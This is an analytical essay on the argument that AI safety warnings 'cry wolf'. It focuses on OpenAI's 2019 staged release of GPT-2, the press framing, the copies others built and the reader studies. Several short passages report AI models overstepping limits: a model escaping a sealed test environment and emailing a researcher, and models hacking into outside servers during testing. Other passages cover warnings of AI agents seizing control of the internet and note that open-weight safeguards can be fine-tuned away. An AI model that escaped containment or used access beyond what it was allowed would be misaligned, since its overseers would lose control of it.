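# The GPT-2 and LLaMA Release Warnings and the Argument That AI Safety Warnings Cry Wolf

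## What the crying-wolf argument claims

The crying-wolf argument holds that earlier warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) proved false, so present warnings deserve little or no belief. The standard example is GPT-2, a program that writes text, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 while withholding the full version for fear of misuse. People usually argue that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, that it released the model anyway nine months later and nothing happened, and that today's warnings are therefore hype too. They often add the example of LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant for approved researchers but that leaked onto the internet in 2023, and argue that the fears about the leak also proved false.

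The comparison returned in 2026, when Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. RubicOnline (2026), a student newspaper, reported that Mythos, when asked to try, had escaped from a sealed test environment and emailed a researcher. The writer then asked who else had once called a model too dangerous, and answered, "OpenAI, seven years ago." OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), does not use the words "too dangerous". It cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Press coverage probably did more than the announcement to produce the phrase "too dangerous". The Next Web, a technology news site, recalled that coverage immediately focused on the decision to withhold the model, and that few outlets covered the research straightforwardly.

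The argument takes its name from Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy amuses himself by shouting that a wolf is attacking the sheep and watching the villagers run. When a wolf does come, nobody runs. The early alarms are false, the boy knows they are false, and the villagers stop listening. Critics of AI warnings often make all three claims at once, but each needs its own evidence, because they aren't always true together.

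### Falsity, insincerity and lost trust

The falsity claim is that the harms did not happen. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, makes this claim very broadly. He groups together warnings of lost jobs, unimaginable risks and AI beyond human control, and concludes, "None of that has come to pass." Only a record of who used the model, for what, and with what results can settle such a claim. A warning can be sincere and still false, as when a forecaster expects a storm that then veers out to sea.

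The insincerity claim is that the people who warned did not believe what they said, or exaggerated it, because alarm was good for business. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, says that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill everyone, because attention brings investment. Jones suspects that a coming share sale lies behind each new warning of catastrophe, and that companies ask for regulation to impose costs on their rivals. Jones calls the companies' own warnings criti-hype, a term for criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' inflated claims about its power.

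The phrase "it was marketing" can mean that a warning benefited the company that gave it, or that the company gave the warning in order to benefit. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a commentary on a model whose customers the US government would reportedly approve case by case, is mainly about the benefit. It argues that a product too dangerous for the public becomes very desirable once the public can buy it. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish the company's motive. Smoke alarm makers profit from warnings about fire, and fire is still a real danger. To show insincerity, a critic needs evidence about the speakers themselves, such as what they wrote in private or whether they kept warning when it cost them money.

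The trust claim is that false warnings, whatever the motive behind them, make the public less willing to listen, and people may then ignore a true warning. Jones makes this claim too, writing that citizens "no longer know what to believe". In the same essay, however, Jones treats AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure as a serious risk, and complains that constant exaggeration dilutes it. So a person can hold the trust claim and still believe some of the warnings.

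A comparison in *Fortune* (2026) of the responses to several departures from AI companies counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which each new warning gets less attention than the last. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, quit Google in May 2023 and warned about the technology, there was little public backlash against AI for his warning to add to. A year later Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, and much of the public took it for company politics. In September 2026 a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, spread far more widely. *Fortune* attributes this to the political mood, including opposition to data centres, and its explanation has little to do with how accurate earlier warnings were. The comparison doesn't refute the claim that people have lost trust in the warnings, because attention is a poor measure of belief.

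The claims also support different conclusions. If the old warnings were false, that may be a reason to doubt the judgement of the people who gave them. If the warnings were insincere, there is less reason to take those people at their word, but evidence that doesn't depend on their word is unaffected. If the warnings used up trust, that is a lesson for people who issue warnings, but it doesn't show whether the next one is true.

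### What a developer gives away with a model's weights

All three claims concern the release of a model, and "release" can mean very different things. A language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text so that it can continue or answer a piece of writing. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a simple example, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, only to predict the next word from the words before it. To write, the program gives every possible next word a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

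The model calculates those probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out roughly random. During training, the software compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, but people often use "the weights" to mean the whole set. At four bytes per parameter, the weights of the largest GPT-2 take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone with that file and ordinary software can run the model, and can alter it by training it further.

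A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights, usually through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's servers, and only the answer goes back. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer has none of these controls over the copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer keeps the training data and code.

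Published weights let researchers and small firms study and adapt a leading model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train one. Users can also run the model on their own machines and keep private data there. But the same access helps people who intend misuse, which means deliberately using a model to do harm, such as fraud, deception, abuse or attacks. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can get around such safeguards by fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training on examples they choose.

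Nobody can reverse a release of weights, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Sites that host models can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), there is also no central point from which to watch how people use or change the copies. Developers can try to build identifying marks into a model or its output, but these are harder to sustain once other people hold the weights. They can also watch for abuse of similar models behind an API and infer what downloaders may be doing. The main argument for warning early is that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release. Early warnings come when there is little or no evidence of harm to point to.

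### Five questions for any warning

It is hard to judge afterwards whether a warning was right unless it is clear what claims its author was committed to. Answering five questions makes this clear.

1. What harm? Spam and human extinction are both harms, and the absence of one is no evidence about the other.
2. Done by whom? A swindler with a computer, a government and an AI system acting on its own call for different defences and leave different traces.
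3. With this model, or with its successors? Some warnings use the model at hand as a sample of what is coming, and these stay open long after that model is obsolete.
4. How likely? People remember "there is a one in ten chance" as "it will happen", and then hold the speaker to the second.
5. By when? Without a date, no amount of waiting can prove a warning wrong, which protects the speaker and ought to make listeners suspicious.

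Jones's essay lists failed technology predictions, including Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would be gone in two years. Gates had named a result and a date, so by 2006 it was clear that he was wrong. The essay also criticizes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance that AI systems will kill all humans within about ten years at 10%. His estimate specifies the harm, the agent, the probability and the period. But it also gives a 90% chance that this won't happen, so ten years without extinction would not show the estimate to be wrong, and a few weeks would tell us almost nothing about whether it is right.

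In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a warning with a much shorter time frame. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he warned that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "might be able to" seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, "unless" companies put more time into safeguards. That period runs from March to September 2027. The warning has no probability attached, concerns what the agents might be able to do rather than what they will do, and depends on what companies do in the meantime.

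The difference between "could" and "will" causes the most confusion, and not only in discussions of computers. Suppose a woman drops her house key in the street with her address on the tag. One neighbour tells her that somebody could use it to get in, and another that somebody will use it to burgle her within a year. If a year passes without a burglary, the second neighbour was wrong. The first may still have been right, since whoever picked up the key might have walked in on any night of that year. Showing that the first neighbour was wrong would take different evidence, such as the discovery that the tag carried an old address and the key opened nothing.

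The cautious neighbour's remark has a different weakness. "Could" is too easily true, since a burglar could also use a brick. The remark is useful only if it gives some idea of how likely a burglary is and how much easier the key makes it. If the back window never shuts properly, the lost key adds very little risk. Researchers call this added risk marginal risk, and Bengio and colleagues define it for AI as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

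If the woman changes her lock the next morning, the forecast of a burglary with that key fails because she took it seriously.

In 2019, OpenAI listed misuses of GPT-2 that it could "imagine". The list was closer to a caution about what might happen than to a forecast, and so is much of what AI companies and researchers have said since.

### Why the argument is live in December 2026

Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei, who announced the pause, had also co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement with six others, so critics who speak of people with a record of false alarms can mean him specifically. A few days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear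 It*, relayed a report by the news site Axios based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to that report, many employees no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable internal models, and some of the debate is now about whether to train new ones at all.

People who issue warnings now can also cite recent events, which OpenAI could not do when it announced GPT-2 in 2019. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three other organisations during testing. ABC News noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails in these cases, and observers disagree about how much the incidents show. The incidents are plainly not extinction, but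 they do resemble what some people meant by loss of control, so whether they count against Jones's statement that nothing has come to pass depends on which harm is meant.

The decision is also urgent. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, then before the end of 2027 people will be able to download much of what a company withholds this December.

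## February 2019: what OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, when it was still a non-profit research laboratory. The model was an enlarged version of GPT, which OpenAI had released the year before. It had more than ten times the parameters and was trained on more than ten times as much text. The text came from 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and that had earned at least three upvotes.

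Nobody had trained GPT-2 to translate, summarise or answer questions, but it could do a little of each because the web pages it learned from contained examples. In *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, a story for The Verge, Vincent (2019) quoted some of these examples, including an English sentence whose writer uses a French phrase and then translates it. GPT-2 did these jobs worse than specialised programs. It set records on other tests, though people still did far better. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored about 71%, compared with a previous record of about 64% and more than 92% for people.

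GPT-2's writing attracted far more attention than its test scores. Given a sentence or two, it continued in the same style. *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) printed a sample that began with two human sentences about the theft of nuclear material from a train in Cincinnati. GPT-2 turned them into a news report with a statement from "Tom Hicks, the U.S. Energy Secretary", although the secretary was Rick Perry. In another sample, about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, each unicorn has four horns.

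OpenAI was fairly candid about GPT-2's limits. It wrote that it had picked the samples by hand and that a good one usually took a few tries. On topics common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time, but it could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It also repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water.

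A success rate of one in two is poor for most purposes but quite good for a propagandist, who can discard the failures. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* reported that GPT-2 needed only 15 seconds to write a fake news article for the *Guardian*. At that speed it would produce two usable articles a minute, but somebody would have to read every article to find the usable ones, which takes much longer than 15 seconds each.

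OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it. That version had 124 million parameters, though OpenAI first gave the figure as 117 million. OpenAI withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training code. Shevlane's Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, says that the small model's licence asked users to behave responsibly and to disclose when text was generated by GPT-2. Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce the licence.

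### The announcement against the five questions

OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or faked posts for social media, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. People were already doing all of these things by hand, but OpenAI wrote that GPT-2, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that technology was "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". It also wrote that the public "will need to become more skeptical of text they find online". These two statements, which OpenAI did not qualify with "could" or "may", are the firmest about harm in the announcement.

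OpenAI's claim about cost was a claim about marginal risk, meaning the risk GPT-2 would add to what already existed, and sceptics noticed at once that OpenAI had not quantified it. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said, "You don't need AI to create fake news." TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* argued that the web already held more fake stories than anyone wanted to read, and that a story spread when it came from a source readers trusted. It cited a group of Macedonian teenagers who ran successful fake news sites around the 2016 US election, mostly by stitching together other people's articles because their own English was poor.

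This is a good objection to the fear about news articles. It is weaker against phishing, where the sender writes to one person at a time and needs only a message that fits the victim, not a trusted publication.

In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI warned about misuse by people. It mentioned "malicious actors", some of them political, who already used automated accounts and teams of trolls. It did not mention extinction, loss of control, or an AI system acting on its own.

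It is hard to tell whether OpenAI was warning about GPT-2 or its successors. The release decision was about GPT-2, but the reason OpenAI gave was concern about "large language models", and it listed misuses of "these models". It also wrote that GPT-2 might represent "the early beginnings" of concerns that it expected "may grow over time". According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives later said that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had not been completely sure that it was safe, and that they were more concerned about text generators in general.

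OpenAI gave no probability for any of the four misuses and no date by which to expect them. The only timeframe in the announcement is a promise to discuss the release strategy again in six months. OpenAI was honest about its uncertainty, calling the decision an experiment and writing, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", but a reader can't tell whether it thought large-scale misuse had a 2% chance or a 60% chance. Anyone who counts GPT-2 as a failed prediction has to assume a probability and a deadline that OpenAI didn't give.

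Nobody can undo a release of weights, so waiting could make sense even if harm was unlikely. OpenAI expected the delay to be short. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue.

People who call the announcement a false alarm rarely mention that OpenAI also expected this kind of model to bring benefits, including writing assistants, better chatbots and better speech recognition, or that it asked governments to monitor how AI was spreading and measure what it could do. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and one of the announcement's seven authors, reread it in 2024. An extract in *GPT2, Five Years On* shows that he had become wary of heavier measures such as licences to develop AI, but was still confident that the monitoring was a good idea.

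### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines. On 14 February the *Guardian*, which had tried the model before the announcement, ran its story under a headline saying that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". The next day the journalism site Nieman Lab kept the "may be" in *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019), but the *Independent* dropped it in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Cockburn quoted OpenAI several times, always from the written announcement, and none of the quotations contains the phrase or anything close to it.

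Other outlets changed the attribution. In Gizmodo's headline, the company "claims" that the model is too dangerous to release. TechRadar's headline, *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, left out who had made that judgment, as did a headline quoted by TechTalks that described GPT-2 as "considered too dangerous to release".

Gizmodo began the second paragraph of its story with Elon Musk's belief that AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat", then said that OpenAI's researchers appeared to share his concerns. Musk had co-founded and funded OpenAI, but he left in 2018 and had no part in the announcement. The story gave readers some reason to think that a warning about spam and fake news was also a warning about a threat to humanity's existence.

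Plenty of the coverage was more careful. Kahn reported that OpenAI was holding back its most powerful versions because people could misuse them for disinformation. Lee (2019), in the BBC story *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI*, also gave possible misuse as the reason, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model* reported GPT-2's test results in some detail. Vincent told readers they could usually recognise GPT-2's writing as a machine's. Even The Next Web, which was scathing about the headlines, thought most of the reporting beneath them was quite deep, but far more people see a headline than read the story.

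In this coverage, no OpenAI employee says that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Clark came closest to predicting disaster. He told Vincent that sooner or later someone would use synthetic video, images, audio or text to "break an information state", and would poison online discussion by filling it with "coherent nonsense". He said this would happen, not just that it could, but he gave no date and was talking about every kind of synthetic media. In the same interview, he said programs like GPT-2 were less mature than deepfakes, the faked videos already in circulation.

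David Luan, the vice president of engineering, came closest to calling GPT-2 itself dangerous. According to The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'*, he told *Wired* that someone with malicious intent could use it to produce "high-quality fake news". He also told Vincent that the team would next give the model more data, and that they were interested to see what would happen, "and maybe a little scared".

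OpenAI staff also made less alarming remarks in the same interviews. When Luan praised an essay by GPT-2 on why recycling is bad for the world, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, said that such quality "only happens a small fraction of the time". The Week also quoted Clark as saying that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm", though this might change after two or three more years of progress.

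Still, the headlines that called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" described OpenAI's decision reasonably well, since OpenAI withheld the model and gave possible misuse as its reason. But they made OpenAI sound more certain of the danger than it was.

Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk*, called one such headline overwrought but "began to understand why OpenAI hesitated" after testing a version of GPT-2 half the size of the largest. Mitchell, a computer scientist, typed in the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and the model continued with fluent medical misinformation that cited two real scientific papers unrelated to vaccines or autism. Mitchell needed several runs to get this passage, which contradicted itself partway through by conceding that vaccines may not cause autism.

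### What invited the stronger reading

OpenAI's handling of the press made the headlines more likely. It emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. Such embargoes are ordinary, but The Next Web objected to the email's contents. About half of it was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing models in general, and journalists naturally combined the two into a story about a model that was unethical to release.

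OpenAI also let several news organisations try the full model, including The Verge, *MIT Technology Review* and VentureBeat, while academic researchers got only the smallest version. The digital rights group EFF argued that this left nobody outside OpenAI able to judge how advanced or frightening the model really was. A reporter can see in an afternoon that the model writes eerily well, but a researcher needs the weights and some weeks to measure how often it does so, or whether a detector could catch it.

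EFF also complained that OpenAI had published only a list of bullet points about risk, not a rigorous assessment. This is the strongest of the criticisms, because OpenAI could have answered it without releasing anything it had withheld. It could have published how many people mistook GPT-2's articles for real ones, or how much time the model saved someone writing phishing messages. The nearest thing in the announcement is a remark that OpenAI could train GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews and then have it write reviews with a chosen star rating and product category, though the list of misuses doesn't include fake reviews.

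OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure" made the danger sound more definite than it was. In computer security, it means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing it. EFF pointed out that text generation has no maker who can issue a fix, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model. The term implies that somebody has found a specific flaw, and OpenAI had not found one.

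Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff and gave them pseudonyms. One senior member, "Cameron", described real worry inside the organisation. Colleagues urged the team not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018, and Cameron remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit that winter and being startled by how good it had become. But Cameron also said that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing". The team thought the field would need new publication habits within about five years, and wanted to start practising them while that would still "seem like a big joke".

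Competition mattered too. In a January 2019 blog post, Google researchers mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a related model. Cameron recalled thinking that other laboratories were about to start discussing the subject, and that OpenAI "should try and frame this".

These accounts don't show that the warning was simply a sincere alarm or simply a publicity stunt. They come from people with an interest in looking sincere, some time after the event, so they are weak evidence on their own. OpenAI's 2018 charter is more helpful. In it, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published, so it did not invent the policy to promote GPT-2. TechTalks was reluctant to accuse OpenAI of creating hype because a non-profit had no product to sell. That defence was weaker than it looked, since OpenAI began to move away from non-profit status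 and raise capital during 2019, and Shevlane reports that onlookers saw the warning as a way of attracting investors.

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics had reacted mostly negatively, with some accusing OpenAI of withholding the model for publicity. Yet Howard, who ran the teaching and research group fast.ai and had no stake in GPT-2, had given Vincent a stronger warning than anything in the announcement. He said the technology already existed to fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter".

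### The four misuses as they stood in February 2019

The announcement gave no date, but Clark told *MIT Technology Review* that he would give the technology "one or two years" to mature to the point where it could be used for disinformation or propaganda. That period ended in February 2021. He was forecasting what the technology could do by then, not what people would do with it. In a 2024 retrospective, quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compared the problem to investing, where someone can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right.

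The table gives the answers to the five questions for each of the four misuses OpenAI listed, with Clark's estimate where it applies. Nobody could have filled in the last column in February 2019.

| What harm? | Done by whom? | This model or successors? | How likely? | By when? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | People running disinformation campaigns | Large language models in general | "Imagine"; no figure | No date in the announcement; Clark: could be possible in one or two years | |
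| Impersonation of others online | Not specified | Large language models in general | "Imagine"; no figure | No date | |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | "Malicious actors", some political, who already used bots and trolls | Large language models in general | "Imagine"; no figure | No date in the announcement; Clark's estimate applies where the posts are propaganda | |
| Spam and phishing | Not specified | Large language models in general | "Imagine"; no figure | No date | |

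## February to November 2019: the dispute, the copies and the full release

Researchers began arguing about GPT-2 as soon as OpenAI announced it, before there was any evidence of whether it caused harm. Critics said that the method was not new, that OpenAI wanted publicity, that secrecy would damage open research and that others would soon copy the model anyway.

### The objections and the answers to them

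GPT-2 had much the same design as its predecessor but was trained on more text with more computing power. Shevlane quotes a researcher who mocked the decision to withhold the full model in a tweet that ended "So it's dangerous now", because GPT-2 had beaten the previous best perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles by only 0.8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 18 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely words.

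Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, pointed to a harder test in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. On LAMBADA, a model has to predict a word from the wider context of a passage, and lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, while OpenAI put the previous best at 99. People score between 1 and 2. So GPT-2's lead was largest at keeping track of a long passage, a skill required to write a fake article.

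Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, agreed in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that there was "no algorithmic contribution" but thought the result mattered anyway. In late 2016, Lowe had searched through the output of an earlier chatbot for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. Howard similarly argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved, and that OpenAI had shown this.

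This objection was mostly about scientific credit, since a spammer doesn't care whether a method is new. But novelty does matter when deciding whether to withhold a model, because withholding achieves nothing if people can already get the same ability elsewhere. Shevlane argues that AI research advances in such small steps that it is hard to say which step is risky. A laboratory that calls its model dangerously new is also claiming credit for a breakthrough, and many university researchers heard the warning that way.

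That fed the suspicion about publicity. Lowe took it seriously, noting that OpenAI had sought press coverage and that a non-profit gains donations from being well known. On how anyone could tell that influence and money weren't the main motive, Lowe wrote, "The short answer is: we don't." Lowe added that it was easier to believe they weren't if one knew the people personally, and that the issues deserved attention even if OpenAI had raised them out of greed. Another researcher whom Shevlane quotes thought that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had explained itself badly, and to the wrong audience, the media.

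Some researchers also feared that exaggeration would damage the whole field's credibility. In a 2020 blog post, one of them wrote "something about crying wolf", meaning that people would stop listening if researchers warned of human-level AI after every breakthrough. The post was not specifically about GPT-2, but it shows that AI researchers were already making this argument about their own colleagues.

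Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, which also published Zelikman's essay, made the fullest case for openness in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Zhang argued that governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone from fallout, whereas people who know about Photoshop are protected because they stop trusting photographs. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to publicise what GPT-2 could do and release the model, so that other researchers could check and build on the work. Zhang also thought that none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse, and noted that in the unicorn sample the animals' "distinctive horn" becomes four horns a sentence later.

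Zelikman thought Photoshop was a poor comparison because pictures mostly back up what people write and say, so a public that learned to distrust all writing would lose much more than one that distrusted pictures. Websites might have to verify every user's identity, or people might talk only to those they already trusted. Zelikman also doubted that deception needed coherent articles. When the US telecoms regulator was deciding whether to drop its net neutrality rules, somebody sent it masses of fake public comments. Their near-identical wording exposed them, but GPT-2 could have written each one differently.

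Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay for a sufficiently dangerous model if OpenAI had committed to a release date. Zelikman would have accepted a fixed delay if lawmakers and researchers could be relied on to respond within a set period, but doubted that they could.

The remaining objection was that copies would soon appear. Howard estimated that making one would cost about $50,000 by renting 80 graphics processors for a month, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A patient person could instead buy eight and finish in ten months for about $20,000. Howard concluded that the world had at least a couple of months to prepare, and thought that time was worth having. However, the cost would stop small organisations but not a foreign government, which Howard considered the most likely abuser. Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know"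 about whether OpenAI should release the model. Releasing it would bring misuse sooner, but withholding it would leave fewer people able to build defences.

OpenAI staff also replied in public. Zelikman quotes Nick Cammarata, a researcher there, who was sad about the tinkerers who could have built things with GPT-2 but thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far. In August, Jack Clark gave a broader defence in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). If researchers ever built AI as capable as people, he said, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and since none existed, OpenAI was making one. This defence doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so it doesn't support the specific warning about fake news and spam.

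### From 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion

OpenAI first called its plan a staged release in May, when it published the second model. It later revised the parameter counts it had given for the second and third models from 345 and 762 million to 355 and 774 million, as it did for the smallest model.

| 2019 | OpenAI | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | Releases the 124M model | |
| May | Releases the 355M model, sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI publish Grover, a fake-news generator, without its largest version |
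| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announces a 1.5B copy and then decides not to publish it |
| August | Releases the 774M model and a first report on the effects | Two graduates of Brown University publish OpenGPT-2, a 1.5B copy; the chip maker Nvidia publishes code for training an 8.3B model, but not the weights |
| September | | Salesforce publishes CTRL, a 1.6B model; the Grover team releases its largest version |
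| November | Releases the 1.5B model, a better detector and an updated report | |

OpenAI also let four universities and institutes study the larger models before release. Cornell tested how readers responded to the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at uses by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. OpenAI's updated report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the terms. Partners had to send an update every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The terms limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

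OpenAI's caution about sharing GPT-2 with researchers led to some of the copies it hoped to delay. Rowan Zellers, the Grover paper's lead author, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered the University of Washington only an interface to one of the middle-sized models, with no weights and no way to change how it chose words. The researchers decided they couldn't do useful work that way and trained their own model. The Brown graduates had also wanted to study GPT-2, and built a copy because they could not get access.

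### The copies

Zellers and colleagues started work in April and finished in late May. They trained Grover on news articles so that a user could supply a headline and a web address and get a matching story. In their tests, readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team held back the largest version, partly to avoid annoying colleagues, but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Zellers checked applicants by searching their names on Google.

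Leahy, an undergraduate who had never used this kind of model, spent about 200 hours on his copy. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". Google provided the computing power, worth about $43,000 by Leahy's estimate, through a programme that gives researchers free use of its chips. In June, Leahy said he would publish the model unless someone changed his mind. Clark called him and described the misuse risks in more detail than OpenAI's announcement had, but Leahy still meant to publish.

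Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then persuaded Leahy with a different argument. He said that releasing GPT-2 probably wouldn't do much harm, but that the habit of caution mattered because the field would need it when it had far more powerful systems. Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break it. His decision is therefore evidence that researchers could build such a habit, not that GPT-2 was dangerous.

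Leahy's model also turned out not to be a real copy of GPT-2. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, Leahy reported that its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109, against 8.6 for OpenAI's model, and guessed that it wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2. He had made mistakes in training the model and in measuring the result. He withheld it anyway, since somebody might have saved computing power by starting from it.

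The Brown graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on its models being difficult to replicate. They published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to show that replication was not difficult. On standard tests, their model did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released two days earlier. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, noted that neither Gokaslan nor Cohen had a background in language modelling.

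The two graduates used about $500,000 worth of free Google computing, though Gokaslan told Shevlane that they wasted most of it and that a patient person could have done the work for under $10,000. Google was selling computing time and wanted researchers to use its chips instead of Nvidia's. After Leahy's announcement drew attention, Google's team asked the pair to release their model quietly.

Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. A user could, for instance, ask for text in the style of a web forum about conspiracy theories. Many critics had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be worth misusing, and CTRL weakened that argument.

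Other groups waited for OpenAI. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought OpenAI overrated the risk of fake news. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters and did not publish it.

### How convincing the text was, and how easy to detect

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch ran the main tests on readers. They took the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each of three sizes of GPT-2 continue it about 20 times, and chose the few most readable versions. Readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the 774M and 1.5B models scored about 75%, which was statistically similar to the score for real articles.

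Picking the best few samples makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran another survey without any human selection. Each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. The difference between the two largest models could have been due to chance, although the best stories by the 1.5B model scored higher than the best by the 774M model.

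One reader noticed that a story described the United States and North Korea fighting "2 long and bitter nuclear wars". Others excused mistakes because the story sounded plausible, and although a number of them suspected fake news, none indicated that a machine had written it. Kreps and McCain measured whether people in a survey believed a single story, but not whether it would have changed anyone's opinion or spread if an unknown website had published it, which the sceptics had doubted in February. Still, the surveys support OpenAI's original concern that people could use such a model to write misleading news.

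They also supported the last step of the release. If readers could barely tell the 1.5B model's stories from the 774M model's, releasing the 1.5B model would add little risk, because the 774M model was already public. But OpenAI had already released most of the ability to write credible fake news in August, so that decision mattered more for misuse.

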